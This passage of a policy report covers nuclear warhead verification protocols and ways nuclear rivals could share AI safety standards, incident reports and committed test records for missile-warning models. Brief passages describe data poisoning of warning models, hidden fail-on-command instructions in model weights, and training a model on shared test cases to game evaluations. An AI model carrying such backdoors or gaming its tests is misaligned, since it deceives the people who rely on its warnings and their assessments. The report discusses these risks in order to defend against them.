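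A total that is wrong by 300 is more than four standard deviations from 5,000. If the host supplies two honest preloads, the inspector will detect the fake. The host has a better chance with one honest and one false preload, because half the time the inspector will put the false one behind the fake. With new preloads and a new random choice in every round, the chance of escaping detection for ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

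The host could instead set both preloads halfway between, at 2,850. Each total would then be off by only 150, about two standard deviations. One detector could easily be off by that much by chance, but dozens would not.

These figures assume that inspectors always notice a mismatch. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out what happens if they sometimes miss one. Suppose there are n items including the reference, and the test overlooks a mismatch with probability β. The host does best by faking either one item or all of them except the reference. In both cases there is one odd item and one odd preload, and the inspector pairs them by luck with probability 1/n. Otherwise the host escapes only if the test fails to notice. The chance of escape is therefore at most

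1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

With ten items and β of 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. Philippe and colleagues think this may be enough to deter the host. A state would probably want better odds before giving up its own warheads. Two more independent rounds would reduce the chance to about 0.7 per cent.

The preload must also vary randomly. In the invented example, suppose the host could put exactly 3,000 bubbles in the detector every time. The average total would still be 5,000, but all the variation would come from the warhead's 2,000 counts. The standard deviation would be √2,000, about 45, instead of 71. An inspector who saw enough totals could measure this spread, square it and recover the secret 2,000.

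If the preload is itself a Poisson count averaging 3,000, the two variances add up to 5,000. The total variance would also be 5,000 if the warhead added 1,000 or 4,000 counts and the preload made up the rest, because the sum of two independent Poisson counts is another Poisson count. The spread therefore depends only on the total, which the inspector already knew. The host gets this noise automatically by preloading the detectors with real neutrons, so its secret depends on the physics of random counts rather than on a computer that somebody has to trust.

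### The 2016 neutron experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They had no warheads, so they arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern under an aluminium hood. They shone a narrow beam of neutrons at the cubes and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. For each test, they added up the results of ten exposures of about four minutes each, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

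They then measured an item identical to the reference and four fakes. To judge each one, they combined the seven detectors into a single score,

T = Σ (N − N_max)² / (2N_max + N_ref).

N is the count in a detector, N_max is the agreed total, and N_ref is the count from the reference item alone. The denominator is the expected variance. It is larger than N_max because the researchers also had to estimate how sensitive each detector was, which added another N_max, and what the reference looked like, which added N_ref. With more preparation, the two sides could make both extra terms as small as they liked. A genuine item should score around 7, the number of detectors.

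| Item | Score (T) | Chance that a genuine item would score this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47 per cent |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453 | Below 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Below 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Below 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3 per cent |

The genuine item passed, and its readings were consistent with an inspector learning nothing about the pattern. Three of the fakes failed overwhelmingly. Inspectors would have caught the fourth if they rejected anything with a chance below 5 per cent, but it would have passed as genuine under a 1 per cent rule.

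Longer measurements would make fakes easier to detect, because quadrupling the exposure quadruples the difference between two items but only doubles the noise. Raising the total count from 1,191 to 5,000 would therefore make every fake stand out about twice as clearly.

The experiment is good evidence that preloading works, but weak evidence that it would catch a competent cheat. Philippe and colleagues tested simple blocks containing no nuclear material, from one direction and at one neutron energy. They recommend that further research use nuclear material, more counts and other energies. In earlier computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues used a more complicated test object and 1,000 counts per detector. When lead replaced the object's tungsten rings, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99 per cent of the fakes, with false alarms for 5 per cent of genuine items. The inspectors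 would retest anything that failed.

### Fakes made of the wrong isotope

Fast neutrons reveal shapes well but pass through most very heavy elements in nearly the same way. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) warn that a host could therefore replace weapon-grade plutonium with depleted uranium or plutonium from a power reactor. The original protocol might clear the fake, and the host would keep the most valuable part of the weapon. The Princeton group has proposed further measurements with slower neutrons to detect such substitutions.

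Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used photons instead. A nucleus can absorb a photon of exactly the right energy and then give off another, an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence. Each isotope has its own set of these energies, which can be used to identify it.

The MIT group fires a beam with a wide range of photon energies through the item. If the item contains uranium-238, for example, it absorbs some of the photons at the energies specific to that isotope. The rest of the beam hits a metal foil, called the encryption foil, which also contains uranium-238, and detectors record the photons that the foil gives off. Thick lead shields block radiation travelling directly from the item to the detectors. The more uranium-238 the item contains, the weaker the signal from the foil.

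The host keeps the thickness of the foil secret, so the inspector cannot work out from a single signal what fraction of the relevant photons the item let through. A signal of 20 could mean that the item let half of them through to a foil that would otherwise have given 40, or a quarter through to a foil that would have given 80. But if the reference warhead gives 20 and the next item gives 35 with the same foil, something is missing from the next item. The host and inspector can guard the foil together to make sure that nobody changes it between the two measurements.

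The researchers made stand-ins for warheads from plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic. In the fakes, lead sheets replaced some or all of the uranium. The lead matched the uranium's mass per unit area to within 1 per cent, so an ordinary X-ray would probably have missed the swap. They divided the difference between each item's signal and the reference signal by the uncertainty in that difference, and set the alarm threshold at 3.

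The three fakes with no uranium scored 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7. A fake with half its uranium scored 4.6. The genuine item scored 1.7 and did not set off the alarm. It scored that much mostly because the beam had changed slightly from one day to the next. Each item took about an hour to measure.

Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes that matter most give weaker signals, so the same equipment would need thousands of times longer in some cases. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility with a stronger beam and 30 detectors instead of three would cost about $5 million and take between 15 minutes and five hours per measurement, depending on the warhead. These figures come from calculations, not tests, but the cost is tiny compared with what states spend on nuclear weapons.

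Secrecy is a bigger worry than cost. The MIT method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the whole spectrum of photons from the foil. Uranium-238 has several resonance energies, and each provides another equation with the same unknowns. With enough equations, an inspector might be able to solve for the amount of uranium in the item. To counter this, the host can add plates of secret thickness to the beam. The inspector could then work out only the total uranium in the item and the plates, which is an upper limit for the item. Vavrek and colleagues also want a thorough study of what the rest of the spectrum might reveal.

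Hecla and Danagoulian, also at MIT, tried to combine the advantages of both methods. They propose using slower neutrons, which make it possible to tell isotopes apart, and a mask that complements the weapon's plutonium part, so that the beam passes through the same total thickness of material everywhere and the picture matches that of a flat plate. In computer simulations, the method easily detected a switch to reactor-grade plutonium. But the host would first have to take the weapon apart behind a curtain, and the inspectors would have to be sure that nothing entered or left the area meanwhile.

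### Failed measurements

The zero-knowledge protocol protects a host that follows the rules and makes no mistakes. In September 2014, specialists from Sandia and one from Los Alamos spent a day at Sandia looking for weaknesses in it. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) particularly liked the inspector's random, last-minute choice. Usually the host controls the whole measurement to protect its secrets, which gives the inspector little reason to believe the result. The random choice gives the inspector some control without access to the data, and it would work with many kinds of detector.

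In the conference paper *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues were less happy about failed tests. They explain that any result other than a blank picture reveals part of the preload. In the extreme case, the neutron beam never comes on. The detector in the invented example would then show 3,000, and the inspector could subtract this from 5,000 to get the warhead's secret count.

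Small errors can reveal secrets over repeated measurements. Suppose the item always sits a millimetre out of place, which adds 20 counts to one detector. In a single measurement, noise of 71 counts hides the difference. After 100 measurements, the noise in the average is only about 7 counts, so the extra 20 stand out. These differences would be largest near the edges of the warhead's components, so they would gradually reveal an outline.

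Glaser and Goldston suggest a remedy that needs no computer. After the measurement, someone photographs the detectors on film and leaves the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private. If they show only the agreed total and its noise, the host hands them over, and the inspector develops the film to check that the host hasn't altered the detectors. A cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a record's content in advance, can protect digital records in a similar way.

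But if the host finds a problem and refuses to hand over the detectors, the inspector cannot tell whether the host is hiding an accident or a fake. The two sides would have to repeat the test, and a host that refused repeatedly would look guilty. Computers exchanging messages can repeat a test quickly, but Marleau and colleagues expect each warhead measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, and doubt that anyone would do many more than tens of them per warhead.

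They also raise the possibility that a host might fail a test on purpose to keep others guessing about its weapons. They note that Saddam Hussein said he had wanted his neighbours to believe that Iraq had nuclear weapons. No physical test can stop a host from failing on purpose.

### How much does an inspector learn?

No real system will leak exactly nothing, so a government needs some way to compare the leaks. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose to measure how much closer an inspection brings the inspector's beliefs to the truth. For one property of one warhead, the amount learned from a measurement is

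log₂(probability of the true value after / probability of the true value before).

Suppose a property has four possible values and the inspector initially thinks them equally likely. If the inspection raises the probability the inspector gives the true value from 1/4 to 1/2, the inspector has learned log₂ 2, or one bit. If the inspection misleadingly lowers that probability to 1/8, the inspector has learned minus one bit. If the probability does not change, the inspector has learned zero bits.

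Averaged over many warheads and measurements, the learning splits into two parts:

I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X)).

Θ is the secret property and X is the data that the inspector sees. The first term, "natural learning", measures how closely the data depend on the secret. The host can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. The second, "corrective learning", measures how far the inspector's expectations of the data, p₀(X), were from the true pattern, so it is larger for an inspector who starts out badly wrong. In a perfect zero-knowledge test of a genuine warhead, both terms are zero, because the data do not depend on the design and the inspector already knew what to expect.

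The standard alternative is entropy, which measures how uncertain the inspector is. Macdonald and Kemp compared it with their own measure in a simulation of 10,000 warheads with up to 100 measurements each. Their measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's estimate, compared with 0.45 for entropy. The difference was clearest when they scrambled the data with a secret number and the simulated inspectors became increasingly certain of a wrong answer. This registered as learning under entropy but usually not under Macdonald and Kemp's measure.

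A host would surely rather have a confidently mistaken inspector than a well-informed one, so this seems the better measure. But it may be hard to use, because the host has to guess what the inspector already believes, which depends on how good the other side's spies are. Natural learning gives only a minimum for the average, and there is no general maximum. The measure also doesn't cover how well a protocol catches fakes, and Macdonald and Kemp had not yet developed a matching measure for that.

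### Finding a genuine reference

Template methods show only that two items are alike. Marleau and colleagues point out that even if all the items match, they could all be empty containers. The inspector needs at least one warhead that is certain to be real, and neutron or photon measurements cannot provide that certainty.

The usual suggestion is for inspectors to make a surprise visit to a missile base and take a reference warhead from a missile chosen at random. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes. Hecla and Danagoulian would take warheads from several missiles and compare them. If one missile in ten carried a fake, a single warhead chosen at random would be fake 10 per cent of the time, but three would all be fake only about one time in 1,000. If the three included both real and fake warheads, the comparison would show a mismatch.

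This is a sensible solution, but it brings back some of the intrusion the protocol was meant to avoid. Inspectors would have to arrive unannounced at an operational base, and the host would have to give up a working weapon. Someone would have to guard the reference warhead between inspections so that both sides could keep trusting it. Each type of warhead would need its own reference. An inspector checking AI in a warning centre might similarly take a reference copy of the model from the live system without notice, but the host could replace software much faster than it could replace a warhead.

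Even a perfect comparison would also cover only the warheads that the host presents. Glaser and Goldston treat the search for undeclared warheads as a separate and very important problem. A state could pass every test on 100 warheads and have another 20 undeclared ones in a bunker. It could hide an undeclared copy of an AI model even more easily.

As of late 2026, no treaty has used either the zero-knowledge protocol or the MIT method. Macdonald and Kemp say the fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Another reason is that the treaties of that period limited missiles and bombers and did not require it. Vavrek and colleagues say nuclear weapons laboratories must assess whether any such method is useful and secure, and they want American and possibly Russian laboratories to join the research. Only those laboratories can test the equipment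 on real warheads. The US paid for much of the research through NNSA, so it could start testing at its own laboratories without waiting for a treaty.

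## What AI safety standards and data could nuclear rivals share?

Governments can share some information about AI without waiting for treaties or new inspection equipment. Some useful information is hardly secret, such as how each side defines a false alarm. Other information, such as a warning model's training data, is so sensitive that a government might not share it even with a close ally.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four ways a state could lose by working on AI safety with a rival. The work could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than it helps the state, expose secrets about something other than AI, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in jointly written software. They conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared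 protocols and verification research than on shared computing infrastructure or on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do.

Their ranking is based on argument rather than measurement, and covers AI in general. In a nuclear weapon programme, exposing other secrets is probably the biggest of the four risks, because almost any detail about the AI also reveals something about the forces it supports. The table applies their approach to six things nuclear rivals might share, starting with the least sensitive.

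| What states could share | Main benefit | What it could reveal | Could it improve a rival's forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Both sides know what a promise covers | Very little | Hardly |
| Test methods | Developers avoid known mistakes | Which failures a state worries about | Slightly |
| Required reliability | Both sides hold their suppliers to the same minimum | Roughly how well a state's systems work | Slightly |
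| Incident reports | Everyone learns from rare faults | Weak points that may still exist | Yes, if they are detailed |
| Test results | Some evidence that a state meets the standard | Strengths and weaknesses of a particular system | Yes |
| Raw sensor and training data | Better training and testing | Blind spots of sensors, perhaps weapon designs | Yes, a great deal |

The order is a judgement, and the level of detail can change it. For example, a precise method for testing one radar might be more sensitive than a vague statement that a model passed a test.

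### From definitions to raw data

Nuclear-armed states do not agree on basic terms. According to the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), "NC3" in China refers mainly to the software used in command and control, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning, decisions and managing the forces. If both countries promised to limit AI in NC3, they would be committing to different things.

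Nuclear rivals also differ on human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The Pentagon's rule for conventional weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". In talks on conventional weapons, Russia has rejected any discussion of the forms and degrees of human involvement.

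A shared glossary would reveal nothing useful to a weapon designer. The obstacle to agreeing on one is that vague promises are easier to sign than precisely defined ones, and a government that wants flexibility may prefer to keep them vague.

A test method describes how to look for failures, for example by switching off one sensor, adding noise, or feeding a model recordings from a launch site that was not in its training data. Civilian researchers publish many such methods, so a state reveals little by recommending them. States with less experience of testing AI would benefit most, along with the neighbours who might suffer from their mistakes. Technical specialists consulted for *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, thought governments could be open about testing standards without revealing sensitive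 methods.

One exception, an example from Bucknall and colleagues, is telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Evaluators use such prompts to find out the most a model can do, but anyone who learns them can also use them to get more out of their own model. Rivals would do better to share methods that expose failures than methods that raise scores. They should also be careful about sharing test cases, because a developer can train a model on them, which would improve its results on those cases and make the test useless.

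Required levels of reliability are harder to share because they could reveal how well a government's own systems perform. A government is unlikely to sign a standard that its systems fail, so a rival could infer from its signature that they meet the standard or soon will.

The two sides would not have to share every requirement. They could agree on a maximum rate of false alarms, because that limit protects each side from a mistaken attack by the other, and keep their limits on missed attacks secret. A limit on missed attacks mainly protects the state that owns the system, and a rival who knew that limit could use it to plan a surprise attack. A state could cheat on the false-alarm limit by adjusting its model to almost never raise an alarm, but it would have a strong reason not to, because it would then miss a real attack.

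Sharing incident reports is valuable because serious faults are rare. Suppose a certain fault appears in each state's warning system once in 20 years on average. A state relying on its own experience has a 22 per cent chance of seeing it within five years (1 − e^(−5/20)). If two states share reports, the chance rises to 39 per cent, and with five states it is 71 per cent. The calculation assumes that their systems are similar enough to share the fault, which is more likely if they all use the same few kinds of commercial model.

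RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats incident reporting and risk management protocols as safer topics than technical cooperation. That seems right for civilian AI, but a nuclear incident report can reveal much more. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported American missile launches after its satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A report containing only those facts would have given American engineers reason to check their own satellites. If it had also included the satellites' positions and the angle of the sun, American planners could have used it to work out when Oko was easiest to confuse.

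Rivals could reduce this danger by reporting a fault only after they have repaired it, and by describing its cause in general terms. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states first agree on what counts as an incident, then on how serious one must be before a state reports it, what the report must include and who receives it. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, which seldom cover faults in nuclear systems.

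Test results are more sensitive because they describe a particular system, including the attacks it tends to miss. Scores from several years would also show how fast a state's AI was improving. Reporting only that a system passed would reveal much less, but the other side would have little reason to believe it. Cryptographic tools might eventually let a state prove that its model passed without revealing the test.

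Sharing raw data would help testers most, since each state has recorded only a limited number of missile launches. But infrared recordings of launches reveal how faint a signal a satellite can detect and which areas it covers, and a warhead laboratory's training data may include weapon designs. The receiving state also has reason to refuse, because a hostile government could alter the recordings so that any model trained on them would overlook one of its missiles. This is known as data poisoning. Wehsener and colleagues suggest an international norm against poisoning data that safety depends on, but no warning centre should rely on a norm to protect its training data.

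### What researchers have proposed

Su and colleagues want AI-specific standards for safety and security throughout the life cycle of nuclear weapons, similar to existing practices for managing cyber risks. Such standards might cover a model that proposes a warhead component, one that inspects the finished part and one that predicts when it will wear out. They also call for thorough testing and regular reviews. They expect much of this work to happen inside each country or in its contracts with private companies, because the systems are sensitive.

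They model the domestic rules on the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on developers of riskier systems. They argue that national regulators could set higher standards for AI that might go into nuclear systems, even within classified settings. The Act exempts military uses, so governments would be copying its structure rather than applying its rules. Grading by risk makes sense because a tool for scheduling repairs needs less scrutiny than one that reports missile attacks. Finding a capable and independent regulator would be harder, because too few AI specialists have security clearance.

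Su and colleagues also suggest adapting a promise that leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which commentators described as a "kill switch" for models that pose intolerable risks. In nuclear systems, they say, a shutdown mechanism could prevent unintended or escalatory use of force. But an enemy that found a way to trigger it could switch off a warning model just before an attack, so the mechanism would have to work locally and leave the crew with another way to do the model's job.

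They propose that states share best practices for safety with each other and eventually agree on common standards. States that already cooperate on strategic matters could begin with a common method for assessing AI risks across their nuclear programmes. All nuclear-armed states could publicly declare how they intend to use AI. Su and colleagues recommend hotlines for AI-related operations, which they think could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan.

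Wehsener and colleagues sort possible confidence-building measures into four groups: limits on where states use AI; standards for its safety and responsible use; better communication in a crisis; and education, collaboration and exchange of knowledge. They order the options in each group by how much effort and cooperation they require. For testing, the easiest step is for an official to say publicly that the country will write and follow standards for its own nuclear systems. More demanding options include a national declaration, a bilateral commitment and standards for a whole alliance. The most ambitious is a multilateral agreement with inspections.

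This is a useful way to plan because governments can take the first steps while they argue about the later ones. But participants in the study worried that states racing to adopt AI would not test it thoroughly, and a public statement does little to prevent that.

Both reports mention "testing, evaluation, validation and verification" (TEVV), in which verification means checking that a system meets its specification. A state could do this in private, and its rivals would have no evidence that it had.

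### An invented standard for missile warning

A minimum standard for one use of AI might fit on a page. The illustration below, which no government has proposed, covers a model that helps analysts decide whether sensor data show a missile attack.

1. The operator states in writing that the model sorts and flags data for analysts. Nobody may use it to recommend a response or connect it to a system that sends orders without a new safety review.
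2. Analysts may report an attack as confirmed only if two different kinds of sensor support the warning and someone has looked at the raw data. They may still report a warning from one sensor, marked as unconfirmed.
3. Testers try the model on large attacks, space launches, broken sensors, deliberate deception and exercise data that has entered a live system. Some of the cases must come from people who did not build the model. The tests are repeated whenever the model or its data sources change.
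4. A trained analyst sees the evidence behind each alert and decides whether to pass it on. Commanders may not punish an analyst for overruling the model in good faith.
5. The crew can switch the model off and carry on without it, and practises doing so.
6. If a false alert reaches a senior commander, the operator tells the other state within 30 days what general kind of fault caused it and whether engineers have fixed it.

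The first rule matters because the same software can be safe in one role and dangerous in another. In Wehsener and colleagues' tabletop exercise, players discussed an algorithm that could either suggest an idea for people to check or confirm an idea they already had. Technical participants thought the first role was easier to defend. People are more likely to stop investigating when a model confirms their idea than when it gives them a new one to check.

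The reason for the second rule is partly historical. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) reports that American officials found that the 1979 alarm, caused by a training tape, was false by checking the raw data from their early-warning satellites, which had detected no missiles.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a second sensor can help. Suppose an infrared model and a radar model each give 12 false alerts a year, and each alert lasts ten minutes. If the alerts are independent, two of them will overlap at a rate of

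12 × 12 × (20 / 525,600) ≈ 0.0055 times a year,

where 20 is the combined length of the two alerts and 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. That is about once in 180 years. But if just 1 per cent of the alerts have a cause that affects both models, such as a shared computer, the shared cause alone will produce a double false alarm about once in eight years. Buying a second sensor is therefore not enough, and the operator has to keep the two systems separate all the way to the analyst.

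A second sensor will also fail to confirm some real launches. If each model misses 5 per cent of real launches, and the misses are independent, both will detect only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of them. The standard therefore lets analysts report an unconfirmed warning.

The rule on human review assumes that people might trust the model too much, but players in the tabletop exercise trusted human advisers more than machines. That is weak evidence about real warning crews, who would use the same system every day and might come to rely on it. Some players were willing to keep an AI system running in a crisis to measure its performance, but not to use its advice. Armed forces could do the same with a new warning model for its first year or two, comparing its alerts with the existing system's before any analyst depends on it.

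Even a strict testing rule will miss some faults. A technical participant in the study argued that nobody will be able to "certify our way to AI Safety", and therefore recommended more red teams.

Two governments could exchange the text of such a standard, and a statement that they follow it, without describing their sensors. Neither could check whether the other follows most of the standard. The incident rule would at least create regular contact, and a long silence from a state with a large and changing warning system would look suspicious.

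A government can agree on a minimum standard for AI in missile warning while still arguing for a ban on particular uses. Some people will object that a standard makes this use of AI look acceptable. Su and colleagues report a similar worry among officials from states without nuclear weapons, who said in private that the principle of human control might seem to legitimise human decisions to use those weapons. The objection is weaker because refusing to write standards is unlikely to keep AI out. Armed forces that want these tools will probably buy them anyway.

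### Joint missile-warning centres

Russia and the United States have shared live warning data before. In 1999, engineers feared that computers that stored only the last two digits of a year would malfunction in 2000. Such a fault in a Russian warning computer might have looked like an American attack. On 13 September 1999, the American and Russian defence ministers agreed to set up a Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado (Kozaryn, 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*).

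Russian and American officers watched the screens together around the clock from 30 December, as The Washington Times (1999) had reported they would. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that each crew had three officers from each country and two American translators. If the officers saw signs of a launch anywhere, they were to discuss it and tell Moscow over a secure telephone line.

The US supplied data from its satellites and radars, and reported other worrying events, such as airspace violations. The American command post under Cheyenne Mountain sent the data to an office building just inside the gates of the base, so the Russians did not need to enter the command post. They could see what the American system had detected without needing to see how its sensors or software worked.

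The project survived a bad period in relations. Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* records that 19 Russian officers took part over the New Year despite the dispute about Russia's war in Chechnya. The danger was expected on a known date and threatened both countries, and the centre was temporary, so neither government had to commit itself to much. No nuclear false alarm occurred that New Year, so nobody knows whether the officers would have stopped one from causing a disaster.

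Although a government cannot predict when an AI fault will occur, it knows when it will install a new warning model. It could invite a rival's officers to a similar centre for the first few weeks after installation. The officers would see ordinary launch reports but not the model itself. If the model then raised a false alarm, they could tell their own government that the host country was checking a fault and did not believe it was under attack.

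Russia and the United States had already decided to build a permanent version, the Joint Data Exchange Center, which was to open in Moscow under an agreement signed on 4 June 2000. *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2000) gives the center's purpose as limiting the consequences of a false warning and preventing a launch caused by one. In 1995, Russian radar operators had briefly mistaken a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

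According to FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*, each side would share information from its warning systems about launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The centre would also store notices of planned launches, which the two governments agreed to exchange under a second document on 16 December 2000. Bleek reported that they intended to share the data in "near-real time". Cole (2000) reported in a short news item in *Strategic Weapons* that each country would hide which sensor its data came from and might reduce the quality of some data. This is thin evidence, but one would expect such precautions.

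The permanent centre never opened. Arguments over taxes and over who would pay for any damage delayed the work, and relations then became too poor to rescue it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance* describes a study of the project's technical, administrative and political limits, when the project was already "non-operational". The permanent centre needed a building in Moscow and a legal arrangement that would last for years, whereas the temporary one had needed a room on an existing American base for a few weeks.

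The National Academies' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) argues that Russia and the US each benefit if the other can detect missile launches reliably, because neither wants the other to mistake a harmless event for an attack. Both also have to watch for missiles from other countries. Better warning also has military value, since it may give a state the confidence to fire its missiles before incoming ones arrive. Even so, a rival might reasonably prefer that the state have reliable warning rather than warning that is fast and wrong.

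A second country's warning is a useful check because it comes from different sensors and software. If both countries trained their AI models on a revived centre's shared records, the models might learn the same mistakes and then appear to confirm each other. The two sides should therefore use the shared data for comparison but not for training.

### Coded locks and warhead safety

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe. Bucknall and colleagues, citing research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, report that the US shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Su and colleagues date both the development of the locks and cooperation on them to the 1980s, which is about 20 years too late.

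The Americans explained the general idea behind the locks but kept the codes and the details of individual weapons secret. They could do so because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the warhead worked, and because both countries wanted to avoid an unauthorised explosion. The disclosure posed little risk to the US, but it is hard to tell how much it changed Soviet practice, since Moscow had its own reasons to control its weapons tightly.

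Later locks were built more deeply into the warhead, so they were harder to explain safely. AI safety measures differ in the same way. The rule "keep training tapes away from the live computer" is as easy to share as an early lock. But a method for making a warning model resist deception may depend on the model's sensors, training data and weights, and a rival who understood it fully might also learn how to defeat it. RAND's related lesson from the locks is that the US must avoid making Chinese AI more capable while making it safer.

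Some people object to any effort to make a rival's weapons safer. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may feel able to send them to more bases or keep more of them ready to fire. Safer AI could similarly encourage armed forces to rely on it more. This risk is real, but it has to be weighed against the danger of a rival deploying the weapons or the AI anyway, and doing it badly.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American help went much further. The United States supplied armoured blankets to protect Russian warheads in transit and equipment to make railway wagons safer. In December 1994, the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Specialists could discuss subjects such as fire, lightning and the handling of explosives, but the agreement did not give either side access to the other's classified weapon designs.

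This worked because Russia was short of money and both countries worried about theft and accidents. The scientists also knew each other. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams had measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. RAND considers a record of contact between experts critical to later cooperation, and the warhead exchanges fit that view. But the exchanges also depended on political relations. Cooperation shrank as relations worsened, and little remained after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

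Rivals can share AI expertise more easily than warhead expertise because much of it is civilian. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in China and the US work together more than those of any other two countries, and that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. However, these researchers are not the people who build warning systems, and NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security between the US and China, ten years after they opened a joint training centre near Beijing. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

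Pakistan distrusted the US even as it received American help to secure its nuclear weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the US feared that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its weapons and nuclear material. The help included training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment to detect nuclear material.

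American officials considered offering the coded locks too, but did not. Some feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the technology, and Article I of the NPT raised legal doubts. Pakistan feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling its warheads. It also refused to reveal much about where it kept the warheads, so the Americans had trouble finding out how it used some of the equipment. The programme could therefore strengthen guards and fences, but not add controls to the weapons themselves.

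A gift of AI would cause even more suspicion than a gift of locks, because an engineer can take a lock apart and trace every wire, but nobody can yet rule out a hidden instruction to fail on command by inspecting a large model's weights. A state that wants to make a rival's AI safer would do better to explain a test and let the rival run it on its own model. This also protects the state offering help, which does not have to hand over any software.

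### The India-Pakistan lists

India and Pakistan have kept up a much smaller exchange for more than three decades. They signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, each sends the other a list of its facilities, with their latitude and longitude. The lists, which the governments do not publish, include power and research reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and places that store significant amounts of radioactive material.

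India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations in 1992 and had done so 34 times in a row by January 2025, including after the Kargil war of 1999 and the air strikes of 2019. The exchange costs almost nothing, happens on a fixed date and requires no meeting between ministers. It also reveals little, because reactors are hard to hide from satellites. The agreement does not require either country to describe its warheads or what happens inside the listed buildings, and it does not provide for inspectors. After the first exchange, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant.

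A similar practice would suit AI, and the two countries could add a page to the lists without a new treaty. The page could list the functions in which each country uses AI, such as maintenance or sorting satellite images, and those in which it does not. It should not follow the existing format so closely that it identifies the computers that run a warning system, because that would help hackers. Omissions would be harder for the other country to spot than a reactor missing from the current lists.

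## How could AI data and test results be shared without exposing secrets?

A rival can learn very little about how well an AI system works from a list of its uses. It could learn much more from test results, but these also reveal weaknesses, so a government needs a way to back up its claims without handing over the underlying records. Cryptographers and chipmakers have developed several methods that could help, mostly for use by companies and their customers. The methods differ greatly in what they prove, and none can establish that a test was realistic.

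### Committing to test records

A state can use a cryptographic commitment to fix the contents of a record without revealing them. It runs the record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the other side. Nobody can feasibly work out the record from the string, or find a different record that gives the same string. If the state later reveals the record, the other side hashes it and compares the two strings to check that the record hasn't changed.

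Short records need an extra step. If a record contained only the word "pass" or "fail", an inspector could hash both words and see which one matched. The state therefore attaches a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveals that number only when it opens the record.

To commit to many records at once, the state hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final string is its root. The state can open any one of 1,000 records by showing that record, its random number and about ten of the intermediate hashes. The inspector can then recalculate the root from these without seeing the other 999 records.

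Suppose a state tests a missile-warning model 1,000 times and sends its rival the root the same day. Before inspectors arrive six months later, someone alters 50 embarrassing records. The inspectors choose 50 of the 1,000 at random. The chance that they miss every altered record is

(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (901/951) ≈ 0.07,

so they have about a 93 per cent chance of opening at least one. It would not fit the root, and the state would have some explaining to do.

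Random checks are much worse at catching a few important changes. If the state had altered only five records, the inspectors would have a 23 per cent chance of opening at least one of them, and they would need to open more than 400 records to raise that chance back to 93 per cent. Five concealed failures would matter a great deal in a system that is supposed to fail less than once in 10,000 tests.

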